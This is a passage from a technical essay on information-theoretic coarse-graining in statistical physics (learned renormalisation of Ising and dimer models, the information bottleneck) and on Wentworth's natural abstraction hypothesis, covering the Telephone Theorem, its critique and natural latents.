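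With 2×2 blocks and a two-valued $h$, the third network learned to weight all four spins equally, which is the majority rule physicists had used for decades. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel allowed four two-valued variables per block, each one copied a different spin, as expected when there are enough variables to store every spin.

They then applied the learned rule up to four times in a row. Systems that started below the critical temperature became more ordered with each round, and those that started above it became less ordered, which let them locate the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the critical exponent for the correlation length from the rate of change and got 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

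Koch-Janusz and Ringel note in their supplement that an exact calculation would preserve the exponent under any blocking rule, so the exponent is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The learned weights are better evidence that the method found the right variable.

### Recovering a variable that looks nothing like the data

The dimer model is a harder test than the magnet, where the coarse variable is another spin and the setup may have made it easy to find. The model's microstates are the ways to cover a square grid with dominoes, each joining two neighbouring sites, so that every site belongs to exactly one domino.

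The large-scale behaviour of the dominoes is easiest to describe with a height field. Physicists give each small square between the sites a height. Moving around a site from one square to the next lowers the height by 3 if the step crosses a domino and raises it by 1 if it crosses an empty edge. The steps go clockwise around half of the sites and anticlockwise around the rest, in a chessboard pattern. Each site has four edges and one domino, so a full circuit changes the height by −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and the heights are consistent. Over long distances the slopes of this surface behave like an electric field, although no single domino resembles one.

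Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their algorithm samples of domino coverings but no information about heights. With two variables per block, the algorithm learned one pattern of weights that measures the slope in one direction and another that measures the slope along a diagonal. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added decoy spins to the grid, strongly coupled in pairs but unconnected to the dominoes. The decoys formed a regular pattern, and the algorithm gave them zero weight.

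They also trained networks of the same type in the usual way, to reproduce the data as accurately as possible. These networks learned patterns orthogonal to the slopes. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that ordinary training does not generally perform renormalisation, contrary to an earlier claim by the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab. A network can therefore model its data well without using the variables that matter at long distances, at least when the network is this small.

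Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, made the method a thousand to ten thousand times faster, so that a run takes about 30 seconds. Mutual information is very hard to estimate from samples, so they used a second network to calculate a lower bound on it. This network scores pairs, each made up of a value of $h$ and an environment, and learns to give higher scores to pairs from the same sample than to mismatched pairs. The better it distinguishes them, the higher the bound. The two networks train together.

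They applied it to a dimer model in which neighbouring dominoes prefer to be parallel. At low temperatures the dominoes line up in columns, in one of four possible arrangements. Above a transition temperature of about 0.65, in the model's units, this order disappears, but correlations still fall off slowly with distance. The algorithm used blocks eight sites wide, with two binary variables for each block.

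Below the transition, $h$ carried exactly two bits about the environment regardless of temperature, enough to identify which of the four arrangements the system is in. Repeated runs found different pairs of variables, but at the lowest temperatures each pair only labeled the same four arrangements differently, which is the harmless kind of non-uniqueness. At high temperatures the algorithm found the slopes of the height field. The variables worth keeping therefore changed with temperature, even though the dominoes and the rules for placing them stayed the same.

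Gökmen and colleagues also checked one of the learned variables against theory using its scaling dimension Δ. This number describes how quickly a variable's correlation with itself falls with distance $r$ at a critical point:

$$\text{correlation} \sim r^{-2\Delta}$$

A variable that corresponds to the cosine of the height should have a scaling dimension of 1 at infinite temperature. The measured value on a 64×64 grid was 1.00037. This check is much more precise than the one using the Ising exponent, and it tests the variable directly.

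Physicists already knew the right variables for both models, so these results show that the method can recover known variables, but they are weaker evidence that someone could trust it on an unfamiliar system. Near the transition, the algorithm also found a pattern of small squares that looks like a third kind of order on a finite grid but would vanish on an infinite one. Gökmen and colleagues could explain this because they knew the theory and because a related quantum model does have such an order. Someone without the theory would have to repeat the experiment on larger grids to find out whether the order persists.

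The user also has to choose the buffer width and block size. According to Gökmen and colleagues, the buffer should be wide enough for weaker correlations to have faded, but not so wide that sampling noise drowns out even the strongest ones. They recommend trying several widths, and either trying several block sizes or using prior knowledge to set one. Greenspan and colleagues consider the method well suited to homogeneous spatial systems. It requires knowing which parts of the system are far from the block, just as decimation requires knowing which spins are next to each other.

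### Why the most informative variable gives a simple description

A blocking rule is little use if it keeps creating new couplings, as dropping alternate spins does on the square grid. In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues prove that a variable avoids this problem if it keeps all of a block's long-range information.

The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose that each block interacts only with the blocks next to it. The distant environments to a block's left and right can then influence each other only through the block, so they are independent given its microstate. If $h$ contains all the information the block has about both environments, they are also independent given $h$. A direct coupling between the two sides in the new description would make them dependent given $h$, so there can't be one,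 and the range of the interactions doesn't increase. A similar argument works in higher dimensions, with a plane of blocks separating the two sides.

The weak point is the assumption that $h$ keeps all the information. Even in the simple chain, the best two-valued variable keeps only 0.356 of the 0.469 bits, or about three quarters. Decimation still gives a chain with no long-range couplings, so keeping all the information is sufficient but not necessary. Lenggenhager and colleagues had no general theorem for variables that lose some information, and instead calculated the results of many blocking rules for a chain with $K = 0.1$. Among rules that depended strongly on the original spins, those that kept more information generally produced weaker couplings between second neighbours and among groups of four spins. This is encouraging, but it isn't the error bound needed to meet the third requirement.

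They also explain why decimation is best in one dimension while the majority rule is better for 2×2 blocks on a grid. In the chain, the sum of the two spins carries more information than either spin alone, as the table shows. But the sum has three values, and reducing it to two by breaking ties at random leaves only 0.347 bits, less than the first spin carries. On the grid, all four spins border the same environment and ties are less common, so the majority rule loses less information.

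The best variable therefore depends on how many values the user allows. In the chain, the best two-valued variable is a single spin and the best three-valued variable is the sum. The sum doesn't determine that spin, so a user who allows more values may lose a distinction that the method kept with fewer. Lenggenhager and colleagues leave open whether the optimisation could also determine the number and type of variables, which physicists usually fix in advance.

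### The environment as a chosen target

The method is a variant of the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000 for compressing data. The bottleneck begins with two related variables. $X$ is the thing to compress, and $Y$, the relevance variable, is what the compressed version should be informative about. The compressed version $T$ minimises

$$I[X;T] - \beta\, I[T;Y]$$

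The first term penalizes keeping detail about $X$, and the second rewards information about $Y$. The number β sets their relative weight. When β is small, the best $T$ keeps nothing, and as β grows, $T$ becomes more detailed.

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon et al., 2020) gives the example of a recorded speech and its transcript. If $X$ is the recording and $Y$ is the transcript, a good $T$ keeps the words and drops the background noise. It can also drop the speaker's accent, except where the accent helps to identify the words. If $Y$ were the speaker's home town, the accent would be the most important thing to keep.

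In the real-space method, $X$ is the block, $T$ is $h$ and $Y$ is the environment. The main difference is that Koch-Janusz and Ringel limit the number of values of $h$ instead of penalising $I[X;T]$. Greenspan and colleagues (2026) describe newer work that penalises it explicitly. The user no longer has to name the magnetisation or the height field, but must choose distant parts of the system as the target. The algorithm can't determine whether that target suits the user's purpose.

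The role of $Y$ is clearest when $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian, because then the bottleneck has an exact solution. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, use this solution to compare it with renormalisation. The solution splits $X$ into certain weighted sums of its components, called modes. Each mode has a number λ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its variance that remains when $Y$ is known. The compressed variable includes a mode only if

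$$\beta > \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

A mode with λ = 0.2 is mostly predictable from $Y$ and enters when β reaches 1.25, while a mode with λ = 0.9 is only slightly predictable from $Y$ and doesn't enter until β reaches 10. The compressed variable is a noisy copy of the modes that have entered. It is unique up to an invertible linear change of variables, which doesn't alter the information it carries. So for Gaussian variables, the bottleneck meets the uniqueness requirement once someone has chosen $Y$ and β.

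Kline and Palmer found that these compressions also combine like renormalisation steps. Two compressions in a row are equivalent to a single optimal one, whose value of $b = \beta/(\beta-1)$ is the product of the two separate values, just as length factors multiply when one coarse-grains twice. For instance, two compressions with β = 3 have $b = 1.5$ each, so together they have $b = 2.25$, which corresponds to β = 1.8. This calculation doesn't use distance, so one could apply it to systems in which "nearby" has no obvious meaning.

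Without distance, however, the large-scale modes need not come first, and the order in which modes enter depends entirely on $Y$. If $Y$ is the surrounding environment, Kline and Palmer expect the top modes to vary slowly in space. If $Y$ is the system's own future, the top modes change slowly in time. They also study a field that responds to a random external source, with the source as $Y$. Extreme correlations in the source can reverse the usual order, so that compression removes long waves before short ones.

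Exact solutions of this kind are rare. Kline and Palmer call it "completely unrealistic" to expect them for general systems without significant advances in the theory. A purely Gaussian system lacks the interactions that make critical points difficult.

### When long-range information agrees with renormalisation

Gordon and colleagues connect the bottleneck to renormalisation without assuming Gaussian statistics. They take the environment as $Y$ and let the buffer width go to infinity. According to Kline and Palmer's summary, the first variables to survive strong compression in this limit are those with the smallest scaling dimensions.

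The two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature shows why this is plausible. The local magnetisation has scaling dimension Δ = 1/8 and the local energy has Δ = 1. Ignoring constant factors, the correlation of the magnetisation falls to 20^(−1/4), or about 0.47, across a buffer of 20 sites, while that of the energy falls to 20^(−2), or 0.0025. With a wide enough buffer, practically all the remaining information comes from the magnetisation, so a variable that can record only one quantity should record the magnetisation.

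Small scaling dimensions are also what make a coupling relevant. In $d$ dimensions, the coupling that multiplies a variable with scaling dimension Δ has the exponent

$$y = d - \Delta$$

In the Ising model this gives 15/8 for the magnetic field, which multiplies the magnetisation, and 1 for the temperature, which multiplies the energy. The variable that carries the most information over long distances is therefore the one whose coupling grows fastest under renormalisation. This closes much of the gap between relevant couplings and relevant variables, because the optimisation returns a function of the microstate that someone could compute.

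However, the result applies only to critical systems, which are exceptional, and only as the buffer's width goes to infinity. In the spin chain, which is never critical at a finite coupling, the information decays exponentially with the width of the buffer, so none remains when the buffer is infinite. Gökmen and colleagues report, as an empirical finding, that the method also works away from critical points in the dimer model. They report that it even located a transition in a model of particles that clump together and break apart, which is not in thermal equilibrium, but they acknowledge that there is no formal theory for such systems yet.

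### Keeping nearby information instead

Bertoni and Renes (2021) argue in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* that to keep the number of couplings small, as Lenggenhager and colleagues want, one should preserve information about the block's immediate boundary, the region that the buffer excludes. They still agree that preserving long-range information is a plausible way to find the variables that matter for long-range physics.

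When someone coarse-grains a single block whose spins interact only with its boundary, no rule can create couplings beyond the boundary. New couplings can appear only between parts of the boundary that used to influence each other through the block. In one dimension, the boundary $B$ has a left part $B_L$ and a right part $B_R$. Bertoni and Renes prove that for any rule

$$I[B_L;B_R \mid h] \;\le\; I[V;B] - I[h;B]$$

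The left side measures how strongly the two parts still depend on each other once $h$ is known. The right side is the information about the boundary that the rule discards. If the rule discards little of this information, the new coupling must be weak.

This bound has an explicit error term, which Lenggenhager and colleagues' theorem lacks, but it can be loose. For example, in the chain with $K = 1$, keeping the first spin loses 0.21 bits of information about the boundary but leaves no dependence between the two sides. In higher dimensions, Bertoni and Renes rely on a less rigorous argument, which assumes that the system looks the same in every direction. They also say that further work is needed on how robust the result is when a rule preserves only part of the information.

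The two criteria are related because a block can affect the distant environment only through its boundary. The variable $h$ therefore never has more long-range information (about the environment) than short-range information (about the boundary). In the chain with $K = 1$, decimation is the best choice under both criteria.

The short-range and long-range criteria can also disagree completely. Suppose that a block contains one spin from a magnet and one decoy spin, and that the decoy nearly always agrees with a partner in the boundary. If $h$ can hold only one bit, the short-range criterion selects the decoy, which carries almost a full bit of information about its partner. The long-range criterion selects the magnet's spin, because the decoy carries no information about anything beyond the boundary. The long-range criterion is therefore better for learning about the magnet as a whole, and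 the short-range criterion is better for predicting what is next to the block.

Even under a single criterion, the best rule for a given model can change with temperature. There are 65,536 deterministic ways to replace each 2×2 block of spins in the Ising model with one spin, and Bertoni and Renes tried them all at a range of temperatures. They also prove that adding randomness can't beat the best deterministic rule under either criterion. At high temperatures, decimation preserved the most information about the boundary. At lower temperatures, the best rule was majority rule with ties decided by one of the spins. Closer to the critical temperature, it was majority rule with all ties counted as up or, equally well, all counted as down. Well below the critical temperature, where most spins point the same way, the best rule recorded only whether all four spins pointed the opposite way.

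A rule can vary with temperature and still meet the first requirement, since temperature is part of the probabilities that a theory may start from. The conflict between the two criteria is more serious, because someone has to choose between preserving long-range behaviour and keeping the couplings few. Bertoni and Renes leave open the question of which models yield the same rule under both criteria.

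## Is an abstraction whatever information survives at a distance?

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method keeps the variable that carries the most information about distant parts of a system. John Wentworth thinks a similar rule explains everyday concepts. In his view, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, while noise in between wipes out the rest.

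His 2021 project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gearbox. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Similarly, an engineer who knows how a resistor's current depends on its voltage can ignore its atoms when working out what happens elsewhere in the circuit.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

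Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, all the information relevant far from the system fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds and models learn roughly the same summaries.

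Each claim could be true without the others. The world might have short summaries that human brains miss, and two neural networks might converge on concepts that have nothing to do with distance. Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions. He hopes for theorems about convergence, but expects to need experiments to learn which ones to try to prove.

The human-compatibility claim is probably too strong. A reader of Wentworth's progress report, which came out six months later and was also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, objected that science would be easy if everyday thought already contained the right summaries, and suggested claiming only that people can use some of them. Energy is one of the best examples of a natural abstraction, yet physicists took a long time to arrive at it, which supports the reader's suggestion.

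In their critique of the hypothesis, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner add a claim that Wentworth's list leaves implicit, which is that the natural abstractions must be roughly discrete. One mind might keep track of a gear's speed ω and its temperature T, while another keeps only the product of some power of ω and some power of T. Changing the powers gives a continuous family of summaries, each keeping slightly different information. Unless something singles out ω and T, the hypothesis fails the uniqueness requirement.

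### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main result on information at a distance, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two random bits. Every player passes on the first bit correctly but gets the second wrong 1% of the time. The tenth player has 1.56 bits of information about the original message, the hundredth has 1.01, and the thousandth has almost exactly 1. As the line gets longer, the total approaches one bit because only the first bit of the message survives.

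In the general case, information passes outward from a source, $M_0$, through nested boundaries. Each boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables given which the inside and outside are conditionally independent. Wentworth's example is a toaster surrounded by layers of air, each of which passes on some information about the toaster's temperature. The boundaries $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ form a Markov chain, in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

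The proof begins with the fact that a boundary can't have more information about the source than the boundary inside it:

$$I[M_0;M_1] \;\ge\; I[M_0;M_2] \;\ge\; I[M_0;M_3] \;\ge\; \cdots \;\ge\; 0$$

A sequence that never rises and can't go below zero must approach a limit, so the differences between its later terms shrink to nothing. Each difference has a useful interpretation:

$$I[M_0;M_n] - I[M_0;M_{n+k}] \;=\; I[M_0;M_n \mid M_{n+k}]$$

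The right side is how much the inner boundary would add, on average, for someone who already knew the outer one. Once it is close to zero, both boundaries lead to nearly the same probabilities for the source. If $f_n(M_n)$ stands for the whole list of those probabilities, $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, then far from the source

$$f_n(M_n) \approx f_{n+k}(M_{n+k})$$

This list is the quantity the boundaries conserve. In the two-bit game, it eventually gives the first bit with certainty and even odds for the second. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves the exact version for variables with finitely many values: two successive boundaries have equal information about the source if and only if they always give the same probabilities for it.

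In his progress report, Wentworth says the idea came from thinking about chaos. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos scrambles everything about the positions and velocities except what the laws of motion conserve, such as the total energy. He concluded that information survives intact only when an exactly conserved quantity carries it, decided this result was useless for systems with randomness, and dropped it. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested boundaries, he realised that the amount of information must level off anyway.

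### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

Information can survive at a distance even if the conserved quantity is not exactly the same at any two boundaries. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, with an independent random error in each, then discards the original. They do the same with each new piece, and so on. Individual lengths become less accurate, but the average length, which is the conserved quantity here, changes less and less from one generation to the next because more errors cancel. If each cut has a typical error of 1 mm, the averages of the ninth and tenth generations typically differ by 0.03 mm, and even after infinitely many generations the average is typically only 1 mm from the original length.

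The progress report's summary of the theorem refers to quantities that are "exactly equal between two parts of the system". *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique, warns that readers will take the phrase literally.

They also point out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every player passed on the whole message perfectly, all of it would survive, and the theorem would still hold. The same is true of a gas that follows exact, reversible laws, since each complete snapshot would determine every other one. Wentworth's argument that only a few quantities survive in a gas relies on quantum uncertainty, which chaos amplifies. Abstractability is therefore a claim about how much noise the world contains and which information that noise leaves intact, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

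Wentworth's slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give some evidence that an abstraction is whatever information survives at a distance. They list the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly two sets of variables vary together along several independent directions. The first three values are 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so one number captures nearly all of the shared variation. But this is a single example, and covariance only measures linear relationships.

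The critical comment *Uncharitable Summary* calls the mathematics nearly tautological, since it amounts to saying that one can't keep losing information forever. That is roughly right, although the commenter found the proof nontrivial. The theorem is useful mostly because it gives researchers something to look for, a conserved quantity. They can search for one by comparing neighbouring boundaries, whereas calculating long-range probabilities directly means summing over every possible value of the noise in between.

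The user has to choose the source and the boundaries, and different choices can give different summaries. As in renormalisation, someone must also supply a notion of distance.

### From short summaries to exponential families

Wentworth also wanted to know what probability distributions look like when a short summary does exist. He started from a classical theorem about sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information the data contain about the unknown parameters being estimated. For a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, the sample's mean and variance are enough, however large the sample is.

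The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s, says which distributions allow this. If the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only for exponential families, which have the form

$$P(x\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,h(x)\,e^{f(\theta)\cdot g(x)}$$

The data and the parameters θ interact only through the two short lists $f(\theta)$ and $g(x)$, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the bell curve, $g(x)$ consists of $x$ and $x^2$, and an MIT handout gives the matching entries of $f$ as $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. The Ising model also has this form, with the coupling $K$ as its parameter.

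In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth replaces the requirement of independence with a weaker one: each variable interacts directly with only a few others, as is typical in physical systems. If a summary of $D$ numbers exists, most of the distribution must have the exponential form. When each variable's boundary contains at most $k$ others, fewer than $k^2D$ variables can be exceptions. For a circuit of simple logic gates, $k$ is 6, so a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions, even among a million variables.

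Readers found two missing conditions. One commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* gave the example of numbers drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum. The largest number drawn is a sufficient statistic, but the distribution isn't an exponential family. *KPD is a weak obstruction* makes clear that the original theorem excludes this case by requiring that the range of possible values not depend on the parameter. Another reader asked what "dimension" means, since one can pack a long list of numbers into a single number, for example by interleaving their digits. Wentworth's proof takes derivatives, so the summary has to be smooth, which rules out such packing.

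If the quantities that survive at a distance led to exponential families, a mind could represent its abstractions compactly, as a few functions and their coefficients. Wentworth announced a proof of this link in 2022, but later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false. So the generalised theorem applies where a short summary is already known to exist, but nobody has shown that it applies to information at a distance.

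### A magnet at a known temperature

The Ising model on a square grid is useful for comparing Wentworth's theory with renormalisation because physicists have solved it exactly. Its critical coupling is about 0.44. Suppose the source is one spin and the boundaries are square rings of spins around it. Spins interact only with their neighbours, so each ring separates its inside from its outside and the theorem applies. Suppose also that there is no magnetic field, and that an observer knows the temperature but hasn't seen any of the spins.

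Above the critical temperature, almost no information survives at long distances. At $K = 0.35$ the correlation length is about 2.6 sites, and two spins a hundred sites apart share less than 10^−30 bits. Renormalisation gives the same result, because repeated coarse-graining takes this magnet to the fixed point at which all spins are independent.

Below the critical temperature, one bit survives: whether the spins mostly point up or down. At $K = 0.5$, about 96% of them point the majority way. The majority in a distant ring almost certainly matches the majority everywhere else, and the match becomes more reliable as the rings get bigger, like the average length of the strings. A ring at any distance still provides about 0.74 bits of information about the central spin. For a large block in place of the central spin, the figure would be close to one bit. Renormalisation gives the same result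 here too, since its fixed point for this phase has all the spins aligned and leaves only their common direction undetermined.

At the critical temperature, the two theories give different answers. The correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, so their mutual information falls roughly as the inverse square root of the distance. Two spins share about 0.036 bits when they are 100 sites apart and 0.0036 bits at 10,000. A whole ring of spins has more information than a single spin, but that also falls to zero as a power of the distance. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) treats such slow decay as the hallmark of critical behaviour.

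| Temperature | What survives at infinite distance | Where renormalisation leads |
|---|---|---|
| Above critical | Nothing | Independent spins |
| Critical | Nothing, but the decay is slow | A fixed point at a finite coupling |
| Below critical | One bit, the direction of the magnetisation | Spins that all agree |

The Telephone Theorem's limit is therefore the same at the critical temperature as at a very high one, although renormalisation is most informative at the critical temperature. Recovering the physicists' answer requires finding which information fades most slowly. Over long but finite distances, that is the information in the magnetisation, as Gordon and colleagues' result predicts. The theorem doesn't provide this ranking because it proves that the information settles, but not how fast.

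This matters well away from the exact critical point. At 0.1% above the critical temperature, the correlation length is about 570 sites. An observer 100 sites away can learn quite a lot about the local magnetisation, and should not ignore that information just because none of it survives at infinity.

### A magnet at an unknown temperature

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the temperature, only that $K$ is either 0.35 or 0.40 with equal odds. The magnet is disordered at both values, so if the temperature were known, no information about the source would survive far away. But neighbouring spins agree 72% of the time at 0.35 and 78% of the time at 0.40. From a patch of 100 by 100 spins, the observer can estimate this percentage to within about half a percentage point, which is enough to tell the two values apart. The patch can be any distance from the source, so information about the temperature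 survives at any distance.

The rings no longer form a Markov chain, because the spins outside a ring now give extra evidence about the temperature. The theorem applies again if each $M_n$ contains all the spins from distance $n$ outwards, because each $M_n$ is then part of the one before it. The temperature provides only about 0.003 bits of information about a source of two neighbouring spins, but nearly the full bit about a large block, because the temperature can also be inferred from the block's own spins.

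In the exponent, $K$ multiplies only the difference between the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, so that difference contains everything a patch reveals about $K$, however many spins the patch has. If the possible temperatures also included some below the critical one, the direction of the magnetisation would survive along with the temperature whenever the magnet was that cold.

Under renormalisation, these two magnets flow to the same fixed point, and after a few rounds of decimation the remaining spins are so close to independent that the magnets are very hard to tell apart. Wentworth's criterion still distinguishes them, because a distant observer can look at neighbouring spins in full detail. Renormalisation discards fine detail even when it can be detected far away, whereas Wentworth's criterion discards any information that stays local, including coarse information. The two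 agree when the fine details are also the ones that stay local, as in a magnet at a known temperature away from the critical point.

In the magnet example, the information that survives at a distance changes when someone reads a thermometer. This also complicates Wentworth's claim, in a reply to a reader of the progress report, that information at a distance is a property of the universe more than of the observer, like the conservation of energy. He could reply that the temperature is a fact about the magnet in either case, and that the person with the thermometer has already learned the abstraction. That is reasonable, but it means that the theorem identifies an abstraction only if the initial probabilities leave it uncertain. Elsewhere he treats such an unknown quantity as a latent variable, which is the basis of his later work on natural latents.

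### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, and Wentworth's replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in March 2023. They consider abstractions important for alignment and had formalised the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, but they didn't accept Wentworth's view that the core theory was mostly complete. Wentworth replied in the comments.

Their first complaint is that the theory measures information but doesn't account for how a mind encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function scrambles a variable but keeps different values different, the output contains all the original information, yet nobody can recover the original from it in practice. By the theory's measure, two minds could share an abstraction that neither could translate for the other. Wentworth agreed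 completely and said this had been his main project for the past month.

Another problem is that the results depend on which variables one starts with. Suppose two particles tend to be on the same side of a line, so each one's position carries information about the other's. A physicist could just as well describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which can be independent. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that nobody would choose variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space. The critics answered that the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable, and that many small local changes of description can add up to one that isn't local.

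The magnet supports the critics. Below the critical temperature, one can describe it completely by recording one corner spin and whether each neighbouring pair of spins agrees. Each new variable depends on at most two adjacent spins. But flipping every spin leaves the pair records unchanged, so one cannot learn the direction of the magnetisation, the one bit that survived at a distance in the original description, from a distant patch of these variables. Wentworth could object that the new description is local in only one direction, since working out a distant spin requires a path of pairs back to the corner. That may well be the right reason to reject it, but Wentworth would have to add locality in both directions to the theory as a further condition and justify it.

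The critics also object to the reliance on infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. If only information that survives at infinity counts as an abstraction, the gear's speed isn't one. Wentworth agreed and said that finite approximations had been a major focus for him for a couple of months. He had kept his proofs informal, he said, partly because he expected to replace the infinite versions.

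A later definition of his, based on redundancy, has a similar problem. Suppose we repeatedly pick a variable and draw a new value for it given all the others. Redundant information is what remains of the information about the original state after infinitely many rounds. This definition doesn't need boundaries. But in any finite magnet above absolute zero, endless redrawing eventually reverses the magnetisation and erases every trace of the starting state. The direction survives only if the magnet is infinite. The appendix to the critique raises the question of which should go to infinity first, the number of variables or the number of rounds. In the magnet, whether the direction counts as redundant information depends on that order.

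The appendix also sketches an unpublished result of Wentworth's that does apply to finite systems. Take $n$ variables that carry information about a target $Y$, and remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about $Y$. The total loss can't exceed the entropy of $Y$, so at least one removal must lose no more than $H[Y]/n$. With a thousand variables and a target with 10 bits of entropy, there is a plateau where removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most 0.01 bits. The information they carry about the target is nearly redundant at that point. The hope is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. The result gives the kind of explicit bound needed for the third requirement, but it doesn't rule out a plateau that comes after all the information has gone.

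Wentworth largely conceded that his claims went beyond the theorems. He said he had been overexcited when he wrote as if the theory had more or less proved that summaries at large distances have few dimensions. He said the step from conserved quantities to few dimensions came from physical intuition and might not hold in general.

He was less apologetic about the critics' request for more precise definitions and full proofs. He thought that formalising an idea before finding the right definitions wastes effort, and that academic habits reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. The critics accepted part of this but thought more precision would help him get to true results sooner. The exponential-family link supports the critics, since it depended on a proof that turned out to be wrong.

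Two months after the critique, Wentworth himself proposed a better foundation in *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023). He said the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half.

### Few experiments, and a rival explanation

The critics were also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He had planned to build what he calls an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form. The hypothesis would pass the test if the algorithm produced recognisable human concepts when applied to the real world.

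The obvious algorithm is impractical because it has to sum over all the possible values of the noise, and even storing the result can be impossible. For 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each, a complete table of probabilities has 10^100 entries. Wentworth hoped to avoid this by approximating each small region of a system with linear equations, which he could already handle. According to the progress report, this failed because chaos depends on how a system behaves over large regions, so you can't tell from a small region which information chaos will erase.

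Wentworth ran some experiments but didn't publish them. According to the appendix, he and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it basically didn't work. A search for "local" abstractions in a network that generates images worked quite well. He told his critics that he runs experiments to find the right answers and isn't yet trying to convince anyone else. That is a sensible way to develop a theory, but unpublished results are weak evidence, and the failure in the Game of Life is as informative as the success with images.

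Even a successful experiment might not show that distance explains the success. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that different learners often arrive at the same abstractions. It compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both need to swim fast. Squid swim in the same water but look quite different because they have no backbone. On this view, learners converge when they have similar data, goals and designs, and may diverge when any of these change. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that abstractions are summaries of what matters far away.

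One reader replied that the relevant pressures may be practically universal, since every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If those pressures are enough to produce the same abstractions, the two hypotheses differ little. If learners also need similar senses or a similar architecture, the information that survives at a distance is at most part of the explanation.

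## When are two agents bound to share a concept?

Quine worried in 1975 that two scientific theories could agree about every possible observation without sharing concepts. The bag from the first section, with one heads-heavy coin and one tails-heavy coin, gives a small example. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice. Alice's model has a latent variable for which coin it is. Bob's model has no such variable, only the probabilities that the first flip is heads (50%) and that the second flip matches the first (82%). Each pair of results has the same probability in both models, so no record of paired flips could favour one model over the other.

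Statisticians have a similar problem in factor analysis, where a psychologist might explain scores on several tests by a hidden quantity such as general ability. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats this kind of model as a minimal version of a generative neural network. The hidden quantity remains indeterminate even if the number of such quantities is known and the choice of rotation is settled. Suppose that everything follows a bell curve, as in the standard case, and that the scores predict a fraction $r$ of the variance in ability. The scores don't constrain the part of ability they fail to predict, so reversing the sign of that part gives a second quantity with the same relationship to every test. The correlation between the two quantities is $2r - 1$. If $r$ is 0.5, two equally good "abilities" are uncorrelated,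 but if $r$ is 0.99, their correlation is 0.98. The ambiguity disappears as the scores come closer to determining ability.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell turn this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be separated in space or time. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but have different latent variables. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is.

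The theorem uses two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work out its value. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, since any patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it.

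Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors in bits:

$$I[X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda] \le \epsilon_{med} \qquad H[\Lambda\mid X_1] \le \epsilon_{red} \qquad H[\Lambda\mid X_2] \le \epsilon_{red}$$

Here $H[\Lambda \mid X_1]$ is the average number of bits someone would still need to specify Λ after seeing $X_1$. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. In the coin example, the coin's identity satisfies mediation perfectly but has a large redundancy error, because a single flip leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is.

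### Any mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable $R$ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines $R$.

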